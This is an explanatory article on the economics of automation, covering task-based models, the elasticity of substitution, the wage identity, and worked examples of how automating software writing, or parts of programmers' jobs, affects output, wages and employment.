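# Automating One Sector or Nearly Everything: What Partial and Full Automation Do to Wages

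## How economists describe automation: tasks, complements and the wage

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Over two centuries these machines have included looms, threshing machines, welding robots and payroll programs, and now artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, answer customers and draft documents. People have long disagreed about how automation affects pay. A machine takes work away from the people who used to do it, but it also makes the product cheaper and the economy richer. Because wages tend to be higher in richer economies, they could move either way.

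The effects of automation depend on how far it goes. If AI writes all the software and does nothing else, the market for programmers' skills changes, and most other people carry on as before with cheaper software. An economy in which machines do all but a few kinds of work is a separate case, and so is one in which they can do every kind. In each case, economists ask what happens to total output, to the pay of the people whose work the machines take over, to everyone else's pay, and to the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. To compare these cases, they describe production as a set of tasks, some or all of which machines can take over.

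### Tasks, and who does them

A task is a single kind of work that goes into making something. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, use the example of a smartphone, which needs design, a microchip, a battery, a screen, assembly, quality control, back-office work, marketing and transport. A job is a bundle of tasks. A programmer writes code, reads other people's code and works out what a customer wants, so a machine can take over one of these tasks without taking over the job.

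Under partial automation, machines do some of the tasks in a job, sector or economy, and people do the rest. Near-total automation leaves only a few tasks that still need people. Under full automation, no task needs a person, though firms may still employ people.

Within one narrow task, a machine and a worker are interchangeable. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot that welds car parts, which can completely replace a person at that task. The firm uses whichever does the task at lower cost. Suppose a packing machine rents for $60 an hour and packs 200 boxes in that time, which is 30 cents a box. A worker who earns $24 an hour and packs 60 boxes costs 40 cents a box, so the firm rents the machine. If the wage were $15, the worker would cost 25 cents a box and would keep the task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*,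 state the general rule that a firm uses machines for a task whenever a dollar of machine rent gets at least as much of it done as a dollar of wages.

### Complements and the elasticity of substitution

People and machines compete to do the same task, but different tasks mostly depend on each other. A restaurant, for example, needs both cooking and serving. If the kitchen doubles its speed and the waiters do not, the restaurant can sell somewhat more, perhaps by laying out a buffet so that the waiters carry fewer plates, but it cannot sell twice as much. Tasks like these are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other.

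The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Two brands of bottled water have a very high σ. Tasks are complements when σ is below one.

With a value of 0.5, we can calculate output by averaging the reciprocals of the task amounts (2 becomes 1/2) and taking the reciprocal of that average. If cooking and serving are both 1, the restaurant's output is 1. Doubling cooking makes the average of the reciprocals 0.75, so output rises to 1.33. Ten times the original amount of cooking raises output to 1.82, and unlimited cooking raises it only to 2, unless some of the cooks go and wait on tables. Serving has become the weak link, or bottleneck, which limits total output because no other task can stand in for it. Similarly, Jones points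 out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

σ also governs who gets paid. If cooking becomes 10% cheaper relative to serving and σ is 0.5, the restaurant uses only about 5% more cooking relative to serving, so a smaller part of its spending goes to cooking than before. Below a σ of one, whatever becomes abundant and cheap loses its share of income. This seems to have happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously.

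### What sets a wage

Suppose a bakery can hire at a going wage of $120 a day. If one more baker would add $150 a day to the value of its output, the owner gains $30 by hiring, and so do rival bakeries, whose offers push the wage up. If the last baker adds only $100, the owner loses $20 a day on that person and lets someone go. Hiring settles where the wage equals what the last worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Across a whole economy the number of workers is roughly fixed, so the wage adjusts until it equals what one more worker would add to output with the machines and people already in place. Workers of equal skill all get this amount, since an employer could replace any of them at that wage.

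All of this assumes that employers compete for workers. An employer with no rivals nearby can pay less than the competitive wage, and a strong union can keep pay above it.

A wage set in this way is usually lower than average output. In an economy that produces 100 per worker with the help of machines, one more worker might add only 60, because the newcomer brings no machines and the existing ones have to stretch further. The other 40 per worker goes to the machines' owners. The labour share in this economy is 60%, and the wage is 60% of output per worker. The relation is general:

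wage = labour share × output per worker

For small changes, growth in the wage equals growth in output per worker plus growth in the labour share. This follows from the definition of the labour share, so it holds in any economy, competitive or not. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from this identity to explain how wages can rise while the labour share falls.

A small example is enough to see it. Let automation raise output per worker from 100 to 130 and cut the labour share from 60% to 50%. The wage goes from 60 to 65. Workers have a smaller slice of a larger total, and the slice itself has grown. Had output per worker risen only to 110, the wage would have dropped to 55. The break-even point is 120. (With changes this large the percentages do not add up neatly: output per worker rises 30%, the labour share falls by a sixth, and the wage rises about 8%.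 In logarithms the sum is exact.)

The United States has had a mild version of this. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay (what the pay can buy) rose 0.7%. The labour share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The gap between the two growth rates only roughly matches the fall in the labour share, because the Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what businesses sell. The identity also does not show why the labour share fell. Besides automation, economists blame globalisation, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of dominant firms.

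Autor and Kausik make a stronger claim than the identity alone supports. They estimate that the falling labour share itself contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the shift towards machines raised output per worker by more than it cut labour's share. This estimate is less reliable than the arithmetic behind it, because it comes from a fitted curve in which capital per hour of work is measured in dollars, and the size of the effect would change with the unit. Their argument also applies only when the labour share falls because of new technology or more capital. If it falls instead because firms with market power take a larger share of income, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall directly.

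### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Economists distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for labour. The first, displacement, is the demand lost when machines take over a task from people. The second, the productivity effect, raises demand because the automated task now costs less, so output expands and firms want more of the tasks that people still do. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), these two effects correspond exactly to the terms of the wage identity. The productivity effect equals the rise in output per worker, displacement equals the fall in the labour share, and the wage changes by the difference.

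The displacement and productivity effects need not be similar in size. In the packing example, the machine costs 30 cents a box and the worker costs 40. If the machine cost 39 cents, the firm would still replace every packer but would save almost nothing. At 4 cents, it would replace the same packers and free a great deal of money for other uses. Displacement is the same in both cases, but the productivity effect is much larger at 4 cents. Economists call the 39-cent kind "so-so" automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the saving is small enough, the real wage of the displaced group must fall.

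The third effect, reinstatement, is the increase in demand for labor when new tasks for people appear, such as radiology after the invention of X-ray machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute slower American job growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

For direct evidence on pay, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wage fall 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fall about 8%. A group that gained 10% more tasks saw its relative wage rise 8.5%. Comparing groups misses any effect automation had on all of them at once, which includes much of the productivity effect. The estimates are therefore good evidence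 that displacement is real and large, but weak evidence on whether displaced workers ended up poorer than they would have been without automation.

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the first model of production by tasks to the economist David Champernowne in 1961. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) used such a model in a theory of growth. In that theory, firms buy labour-saving machines only where wages are high enough to justify them, and the remaining work becomes more valuable because more capital supports it. The theory implied that labour's share of income would shrink towards zero as automation continued, but in most countries it had stayed near two-thirds for decades.

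Economists have offered two solutions to this problem. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) allows new tasks for people to appear alongside automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) instead treats the work of machines and people as complements. As machines multiply, the things they make become cheap and spending moves towards the work that people still do, so labour can keep a large share of income even when machines do most tasks.

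### The example economy

A simplified version of the model that Aghion and colleagues built can be worked out by hand and lets us compare different degrees of automation on the same terms. It has one worker, who represents the whole workforce, and X machines, so X is the number of machines per worker. Each machine does as much as one worker on any task it can do. Machines do a fraction b of the tasks and people do the remaining 1−b. All tasks matter equally, and σ is 0.5, a middling value among published estimates.

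The X machines spread evenly over the b tasks they do, so each task gets X/b machines. The worker's time spreads evenly over the remaining tasks, so each gets 1/(1−b) of a worker. As b rises, the worker concentrates on fewer tasks and gets more of each one done. We find output with the upside-down averaging from the restaurant example. Each machine task contributes b/X, and machine tasks are a fraction b of the total, so together they contribute b²/X. Each human task contributes 1−b, and human tasks are the other 1−b of the total, so together they contribute (1−b)². Output is one over the sum, or 1/(b²/X + (1−b)²).

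The wage is the rate at which output grows as labour increases, with the machines held fixed. It equals Y²(1−b)², and dividing it by output gives the labour share.

| Quantity | Formula | Value when b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, Y | 1 / (b²/X + (1−b)²) | 1 |
| Wage | Y²(1−b)² | 1 |
| Labour share | Y(1−b)² | 1 |

When b is zero, people do everything, and output and the wage are both 1. So a wage of 2 means that pay buys twice as much as it did before any automation.

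The two terms in the denominator of the output formula measure how much the machine tasks and the human tasks each hold back output. Adding machines shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The labour share is the second term divided by the sum of both, so workers earn a large share of income when their tasks are the main limit on output. The wage is the square of Y(1−b). As machines take over tasks, displacement shrinks 1−b and productivity raises Y, so the wage rises only if Y grows by a larger factor than 1−b shrinks.

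The formulas apply only where machines are the cheaper choice, which here means that each automated task has more machines than each remaining task has workers, or X > b/(1−b). If machines are scarcer than that, firms leave some tasks to people even though machines could do them. So b is the share of tasks that machines do, which may be smaller than the share they could do.

This small model leaves out a great deal, and some of the omissions, most importantly saving, bias the results. X is chosen by hand, whereas in a real economy high returns on machines lead people to build more of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in their 2018 paper that automation may lower wages while the stock of capital is fixed. When Acemoglu and colleagues let firms obtain as much capital as they want at a constant cost, automation always raises the average wage, provided that markets are competitive and that doubling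 all inputs doubles output. A small X therefore represents the years before investment catches up, and a large X the years after.

The example economy also starts with no capital in use, not even buildings or lorries, so labour initially receives all the income. In the United States it receives little more than half. This starting point makes the model more favourable to workers than it looks. As long as firms use machines only where they are cheaper, the wage in the example can fall from a level it reached earlier, but not below its starting value of 1. A real economy already uses machines everywhere, so it starts part-way along that path, where further automation can push wages below today's level.

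There is no land either. Land would earn rent, and because its supply is fixed, it could also become a bottleneck.

The model also does not distinguish workers by skill. They all move freely between tasks and earn the same wage, so nobody is stuck in a shrinking occupation or spends months looking for work. Studying the pay of one group, such as programmers, would require adding a second type of worker with a separate wage. The list of tasks is also fixed, which rules out reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers.

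## Software writing is automated and nothing else is

Suppose AI systems can write any program immediately and for almost nothing, while all other work is done as before. Nurses, roofers and lawyers can have as much software as they like, as good as they like, but their own work takes as long as it did last year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that this would raise total US output by about 2%, which is less than American output per hour grew over the past year.

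The calculation uses software's share of the economy and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists can dispute both numbers, along with the assumption that nothing else would change. Programmers' pay is a separate matter because it depends on how much of their job the AI takes over.

### The value of unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti sort all work into two groups, in this case software (S) and everything else (E). With σ at 0.5, output follows from the same averaging of reciprocals as in the restaurant example, except that software gets a small weight a and the rest gets 1−a:

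1/Y = a/S + (1−a)/E

Under competition, the price of software equals what one more unit of it adds to output, so software's share of income, s, equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. The labour share in the example economy came from the same rule. If 2% of all income goes to software, the term a/S makes up 2% of the sum and everything else makes up the other 98%.

Now let S grow without limit while E stays where it is. The term a/S shrinks to zero and the sum loses 2% of its value:

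1/(new Y) = (1−s)/Y

Turning both sides over gives new Y/Y = 1/(1−s). With s at 2%, that is 1/0.98, or 1.0204, a gain of about 2%.

For other values of σ, each amount enters the average raised to a power p, where p = (1−σ)/σ. This power is 1 when σ is 0.5, and it grows as tasks become harder to substitute:

1/Y^p = a/S^p + (1−a)/E^p

Software's income share is again its part of the sum, so unlimited software again leaves the fraction 1−s. That makes (new Y/Y)^p equal to 1/(1−s), and taking the p-th root gives the general formula:

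gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If s is 2%, unlimited software raises output by 0.7% when σ is 0.25, by 2% when it is 0.5 and by 6% when it is 0.75. When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s times σ/(1−σ). When σ is 0.5, σ/(1−σ) equals one, so unlimited software adds about as much to output as the economy now spends on software.

### Why the gain is finite

Many people would expect infinite productivity in any sector to bring infinite output, and it would if σ were exactly one. At that value, when the price of software falls, its use rises just enough to keep its share of spending constant. Software would earn 2% of income, as it does today, however much its quantity grew. Each doubling would therefore raise output by the same 1.4%, and output could grow without limit. But a million times as much software would raise output by only 32%.

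When σ is 0.5, software's share of income shrinks as the amount of software grows, and each further addition raises output by less. Doubling the amount of software raises output by 1% and cuts software's share to about 1%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 1.8%, close to the maximum possible gain of 2%, and cuts the share to 0.2%. Total output is therefore almost the same whether AI makes programming ten times more productive or infinitely productive.

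Everything except writing software remains scarce. Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The output gain becomes very sensitive to σ as σ nears one. It is 20% at σ = 0.9 and 47% at 0.95, and at 0.99 output rises more than sevenfold. So the conclusion that automating software is a small event depends on σ being well below one.

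### The same case in the example economy

Suppose machines take over software writing, which makes up 2% of tasks in the example economy (b = 0.02). There are 99 machines per worker (X = 99), all writing software. Each software task now gets 99/0.02 = 4,950 times as much work as it did when people did everything, which is large enough to treat as infinite.

The machine term in the output formula, b²/X, is then about 0.000004, and the human term, (1−b)², is 0.9604. Output is one over their sum, or 1.041, and the wage is also 1.041, so both have risen about 4%. The labour share is practically 100%, because software has become so abundant that its owners earn almost nothing from it.

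This is twice the gain that the infinite-automation formula gives, because the programmers in the example economy move into other work and the remaining tasks get 2% more labour than before. Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of all other work fixed, which amounts to leaving the programmers idle. We can do the same in the example by cutting the workforce from 1 to 0.98. Each remaining task then gets as much labour as it had at the start, and output is 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

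| | Displaced programmers stay idle | Displaced programmers do other work |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +2% | +4% |
| Wage of everyone in work | +4% | +4% |

The wage is the same in both columns because human work is the only scarce input once software is practically free. Each extra worker therefore adds the same amount to output, however many people are already working. In a real economy, offices and land would not expand at once, so the extra workers would lower wages a little.

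When the programmers stay idle, everyone else still gains 4% from a 2% rise in output, because they also receive the 2% of income that used to go to software. This does not depend on the example's assumption that labour starts with all the income. An economy that produces 100 and pays 2 for software has 98 left for everybody else. With unlimited software it produces 102, all of which goes to everybody else. The amounts of other work and other machines have not changed, so workers and machine owners split the larger sum in the old proportions, and wages and profits outside software both rise about 4%. The rise would be 2.7% with σ at 0.25 and 8.4% with σ at 0.75.

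The result depends on competition between software suppliers. If a single company owned the only AI that could program, and charged slightly less than programmers used to cost, that company would get most of the gain and other people's pay would hardly change.

Workers in the example are interchangeable, but American software developers earn about twice the average wage, so they would probably produce less in their next jobs. If they earned the average wage, their move into other work would add closer to 1% than 2% to output.

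### How big the software sector is

The 2% share is a rounded figure. Jones and Tonetti support it with the American publishing industry's share of gross domestic product (GDP), which was less than 1.7% in 2021. That industry includes newspapers and book publishers as well as software companies, but it leaves out the programs that banks, carmakers and hospitals write for themselves.

A better measure is business investment in software of every kind. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series puts this at $693 billion in 2024, or about 2.4% of GDP. By the last quarter of 2025, it was running at $782 billion a year, or about 2.5%. These totals include the software that firms write for their own use, which the Bureau's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* series puts at only $97 billion in 2024, a third of one percent of GDP.

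Software that a firm writes for itself has no market price, so the Bureau adds up what it cost to make. Calderon and Rassier (2022), who apply a similar method to the data that companies collect, show how much judgement this takes. Statisticians have to estimate which jobs in an occupation involve the relevant work and what share of the working day goes into it. An error in either estimate would carry over into the total.

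The investment figure covers only private businesses, so it also excludes software that governments invest in and households buy. Some development work is probably counted as research in the accounts instead. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported on a government analysis in which software's share of business research and development rose from 20% in 2006 to 32% in 2016.

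Another way to check the 2% is to add up what programmers earn. Office Blues' *Software Developers* page, which republishes official survey data, lists 1.69 million developers in May 2025 at a mean wage of $148,100, for a total of $250 billion, or about 0.8% of GDP. Data USA's *Software developers* page lists 2.02 million in 2024 at a mean of $154,076, for a total of $311 billion, or 1.1%. The official survey leaves out the self-employed, which may explain part of the gap.

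| Measure | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing industry, including software, 2021 | | under 1.7% |
| Private investment in software, 2024 | $693 billion | 2.4% |
| Of which written by firms for themselves | $97 billion | 0.3% |
| Developers' wages, official survey, May 2025 | $250 billion | 0.8% |
| Developers' wages, larger count, 2024 | $311 billion | 1.1% |

The wage figures exclude benefits, which typically add about 40% to an American employer's wage bill. With benefits included, developers cost between 1.1% and 1.5% of GDP. The rest of business spending on software goes to testers, managers, salespeople, computers and software companies' profits.

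The share s to use in the formula depends on what becomes free. If AI replaces only the developers' labour, s is between 1% and 1.5%, and so is the gain in output when σ is 0.5. If competition also eliminates the other costs and the profits, s is closer to 2.5%. If the official figures miss a great deal and the true share is 4%, the gain is 4.2%. The 2% estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but no plausible correction to the size of the sector would make the gain large.

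The example economy sets b at 0.02. Here that should be compared with developers' share of wages, since labour in the example starts with all the income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), American employers had 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 at a mean wage of $69,770, for a total wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Developers hold 1.1% of those jobs and earn 2.3% of the wages.

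### How big σ is

The choice of σ matters more than the size of the sector. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the gain.

Direct estimates of substitution between tasks are scarce, so Jones and Tonetti rely on a related and much-studied measure, the elasticity of substitution between capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of it from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would make the effect of automating only software much larger. But they attribute that average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and models that leave out how firms choose their amount of capital. Correcting for these lowers the average to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025), who finds about 0.4 to 0.5.

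Jones and Tonetti treat all of these estimates as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and it can also automate more tasks. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, while σ covers only the first, so σ should be lower. They choose 0.3, at which unlimited software adds 0.9% to output.

Their other evidence for a σ below one is the fall in computers' share of income since about 2000. This evidence is stronger than it first seems, because computers were taking over new tasks throughout those years, which should have raised their share.

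The figures for software itself suggest the opposite. Investment in it rose 45% between 2020 and 2024, somewhat faster than GDP, while its price fell. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product* series values the software that firms bought in 2024 at $772 billion in 2017 prices. Firms paid $693 billion for it, so software cost about 10% less than in 2017, while most other things cost considerably more. A product that becomes cheaper and takes a larger share of spending appears to have a σ above one.

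Aum and Shin, in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find the same pattern in company data from South Korea. They estimate how easily equipment and software each replace labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. It is 0.6 for equipment, in line with most other studies of firms, and 1.6 for software. They conclude that the rise of software accounts for two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018. About half of this effect came from firms replacing workers with software, and the other half from higher markups, the gap between what a firm charges and what its product costs to make. The higher markups also give a reason to question the assumption that competition passes the gains from cheap software on to everyone.

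If 1.6 were the right value for σ, the result would change completely:

| Amount of software | Output gain, σ = 0.5 | Output gain, σ = 1 | Output gain, σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 times | 1.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 times | 2.0% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 million times | 2.0% | 32% | output 56 times as high |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | unlimited | unlimited |

But the Korean estimate measures something broader than σ. When a firm buys accounting software and lets two bookkeepers go, software has taken over a task that people used to do. Aum and Shin's data rightly count this as substitution between software and labour, but in the case where AI writes software and nothing else changes, the bookkeepers by definition keep their tasks. So the estimate of 1.6 is weak evidence that the 2% is wrong for that case, and much better evidence that the case would not last, because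 cheap software has tended to replace people in other kinds of work.

High estimates are also less reliable when the change is extreme, because economists estimate elasticities from ordinary variation, such as one firm using 20% more software than another. The *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a paper on AI and economic growth, argues that an elasticity that starts high may not stay high, because some stages of production are more flexible than others. An online shop can easily replace sales clerks with software, but it still needs drivers to deliver the parcels. Better software saves a lot of labour at first, but once the clerks are gone, most of the remaining work is driving, and more software does little to reduce it. The table holds σ constant even for a thousand or a million times as much software, so in that range the figures in the column for 1.6 are probably much too high.

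### New products

Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks, so their calculation leaves out products that do not exist yet. If programming were free, people would surely create some. A small shop could have the kind of stock-control system that only a supermarket chain can afford today, and people with rare illnesses could have apps made for them.

Many products that seem new are new ways of doing something old. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which farmers have done by hand, with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They treat such inventions as improvements in the machines for an existing task. On this view, a new software product raises output by taking over a task that currently costs something, such as finding a route or filling in a tax return, and the formula still applies with a larger s. If new software products eliminated the cost of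 tasks that make up another 2% of the economy's spending, the gain in output would rise from 2% to about 4%. To reach 10%, software would have to take over work that now accounts for 9% of GDP.

Products with no predecessor are harder to model. If tasks are complements, adding a necessary task can lower output, because that task can hold production back. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people value variety for its own sake and new goods bring new tasks. They report that it was more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Neither version sets a firm upper limit on what new products could be worth. People might also value free software far more than GDP shows, because GDP mostly measures what people pay for.

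### Software that automates other work

Jones and Tonetti's historical work suggests how much growth is lost when machines improve but no new tasks are automated. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines for tasks that were already automated, productivity would have lost at least 87% of its growth between 1950 and 2023. Productivity growth here means the growth in output that extra workers and extra machines do not explain. Instead of rising about 2.4-fold, productivity would have risen by little more than a tenth.

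The exact figure is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the tasks and judge how far each had been automated in each decade. The loss also varies with σ, from 57% of productivity growth when σ is 0.1 to more than all of it when σ is 0.5. But it is large throughout that range, and if AI-written software followed the same pattern, most of its effect would come from outside the software sector.

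Suppose that, in the example economy, cheap programming lets machines take over 10% of all tasks instead of 2%, with the same 99 machines per worker. Output and the wage then rise by 23% instead of 4%. Software cannot do this alone, since many of the newly automated tasks would need robots, sensors or vehicles, which firms would have to build and reorganise around. Office work needs less equipment, so cheap software is most likely to spread there.

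### Faster AI research

AI systems are themselves software, and the people who improve them spend much of their time programming. If AI can do that work, it can help build its successor, which could then do the work better. The argument that this loop would sustain itself depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Suppose automated researchers take a year to double the efficiency of AI software, so that twice as many of them can run on the same computers. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 0.8 of a year, the third 0.64, and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 1.25 years and the process slows down.

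Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers in the field has grown, and finds that the software probably improved faster. This would mean that AI progress accelerates once AI does the research. The paper argues that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* is more cautious. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, against about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip design and 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more chips. These numbers are judgements about progress in AI, not about output or wages.

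Accelerating progress in AI software would not by itself change Jones and Tonetti's 2%, because they already assume that software is infinitely productive. AI that improves itself would affect the rest of the economy only if it were also used for something other than improving AI.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within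 six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

Of the three omissions, this one could change the result most. An economy on Davidson and colleagues' path would pass a 2% gain almost at once. But that path also depends on three things the narrow case rules out: the 5% of work automated elsewhere, spillovers into other research, and bottlenecks that ease quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's own long-run simulations, where automation also speeds up research, the economy accelerates much more slowly because the remaining human tasks limit growth.

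## Programmers when AI does part of their job

A programmer finds out what a customer needs, designs a program, writes the code and tests it. If AI does some of these tasks, the programmer can finish more software in a week, and the remaining work may be worth more per hour. Pay can therefore rise for years as AI takes over more of the tasks, then fall when AI does them all and nobody needs to hire a programmer.

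### Freed time

*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, studies jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task can spoil the whole. Programming is often like this. A payroll program with flawless code is useless if its tax rules are wrong. In the model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the remaining tasks and does them better.

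Suppose a programmer spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, one of which is writing code. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and ten hours gives a quality of 1. The week's output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If an AI system then writes the code exactly as well as the programmer did in ten hours, the programmer can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33 cubed, or 2.37.

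| Tasks AI does | Hours on each remaining task | Output | AI quality needed on the newest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | | 1 | 4 |

The last column shows how good the AI system must be for handing over one more task to leave output unchanged. For the first task, it can be less than half as good as the programmer, because the time it frees makes up for the loss. For the last task, it must be four times as good as the programmer was at the start, because the programmer would otherwise spend the whole week on that task. A firm might still accept worse software to save the programmer's wage.

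The example overstates the programmer's gains, because doubling the time on a task rarely doubles its quality. If quality grew only with the square root of time, output would peak at 2 instead of 4, but it would still rise while the programmer had tasks left and drop when AI took over the last one.

The same numbers show why firms may automate in jumps. Suppose each AI tool costs 1.45 a week, measured in the same units as output. One tool adds only 1.37 to output, so a firm that buys just one loses money. Two tools add 3 and cost 2.90, so the firm buys both or neither. Gans and Goldfarb find that such jumps can happen even when AI improves smoothly.

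They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because machines make the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They therefore distrust exposure indices, which rate each task by whether AI could do it and combine the ratings into one score for the job. In the table, the programmer with one task left produces four times as much as before, even though a score of 75% makes the job sound nearly finished.

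This argument assumes that people keep the tasks they do best, but Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat production as a sequence of steps, and AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain. Even if a person is better at the third of five steps, it may be cheaper to let AI do all five than to stop and involve the person. They find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. Programmers could therefore lose some tasks before AI does them well.

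### The last task

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, examines what changes when the last task is automated. In the model, work has two complementary parts, and machines and people can replace one another in any part that both can do. Under partial automation, only people can do the second part. Once there are enough machines, everyone works on that part, and each additional machine makes their work scarcer relative to the machines' work and raises their pay. When machines can do the second part too, they compete directly with workers.

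The example economy can model a programmer's job if coding is half the tasks (b = 0.5) and design is the other half. X is now the number of machines per programmer. Pay is measured in units of software, with pay before automation set to 1.

| Machines per programmer | Pay, AI only codes | Programmers' share of income | Pay, AI codes and designs | Programmers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
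| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 99 | 3.92 | 99% | 1 | 1% |

While design still needs people, pay rises towards a ceiling of 4. If AI learns to design when there are 99 machines per programmer, pay drops from 3.92 to 1, because a programmer then adds only as much as one more machine. In Growiec's version, if people and machines differ slightly, pay still rises a little after full automation, though more slowly than output.

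If AI automates only programming, output in the last row is 100 times its original level, so the price of software would fall. Pay of 1 in units of software would then buy much less food or housing than before. Most programmers would leave for other work, which would still be available.

Growiec illustrates the switch with photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, after decades of partial automation, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram and sold it two years later for more than a billion dollars. The comparison is loose, since Instagram depended on phones that other companies' workers had designed and built. Growiec's other example, Amazon's replacement of the bookshop chain Borders, fits worse, because Amazon employs well over a million people. In both cases, companies with new technology displaced older ones, but their products still needed human work.

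### Demand for software

People also buy more software when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI does a fraction a of the work on every program at almost no cost, and competition makes firms pass the saving on to customers. If programmers' time is the only cost and their wage stays the same, the price falls to about 1−a times its old level.

The response of buyers depends on the price elasticity of demand, written η (eta), which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. At the new price, people buy (1−a)^(−η) times as much software. Each program needs only 1−a times as much human work, so employment changes by the factor

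(1−a) × (1−a)^(−η) = (1−a)^(1−η)

When AI does half the work, employment falls to 0.71 times its old level if η is 0.5 and rises to 1.41 times if η is 1.5.

| Share of work AI does | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 1.5, AI costs 1% as much as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 | 2.78 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 3.56 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 100%, the formula breaks down because it implies a price of zero and, if η is above one, unlimited demand. People can use only so much software, and even unlimited demand would create no work for programmers if AI did all of it. The last column assumes a small cost instead of "almost no cost". Employment then peaks at 3.9 times its old level when AI does about 98% of the work, and falls to zero as AI takes over the last 2%. An occupation could therefore grow for a long time and then disappear with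 little warning.

The table holds pay fixed and lets the number of programmers adjust. If the number of programmers were fixed instead, pay would change by the factor (1−a)^(1/η − 1). Automating half the job would then halve pay when η is 0.5 and raise it 26% when η is 1.5. The actual outcome lies between these two cases, with both pay and employment adjusting. If 10% higher pay attracts about 10% more programmers, automating half the job cuts both pay and employment by 21% when η is 0.5 and raises both by 15% when η is 1.5.

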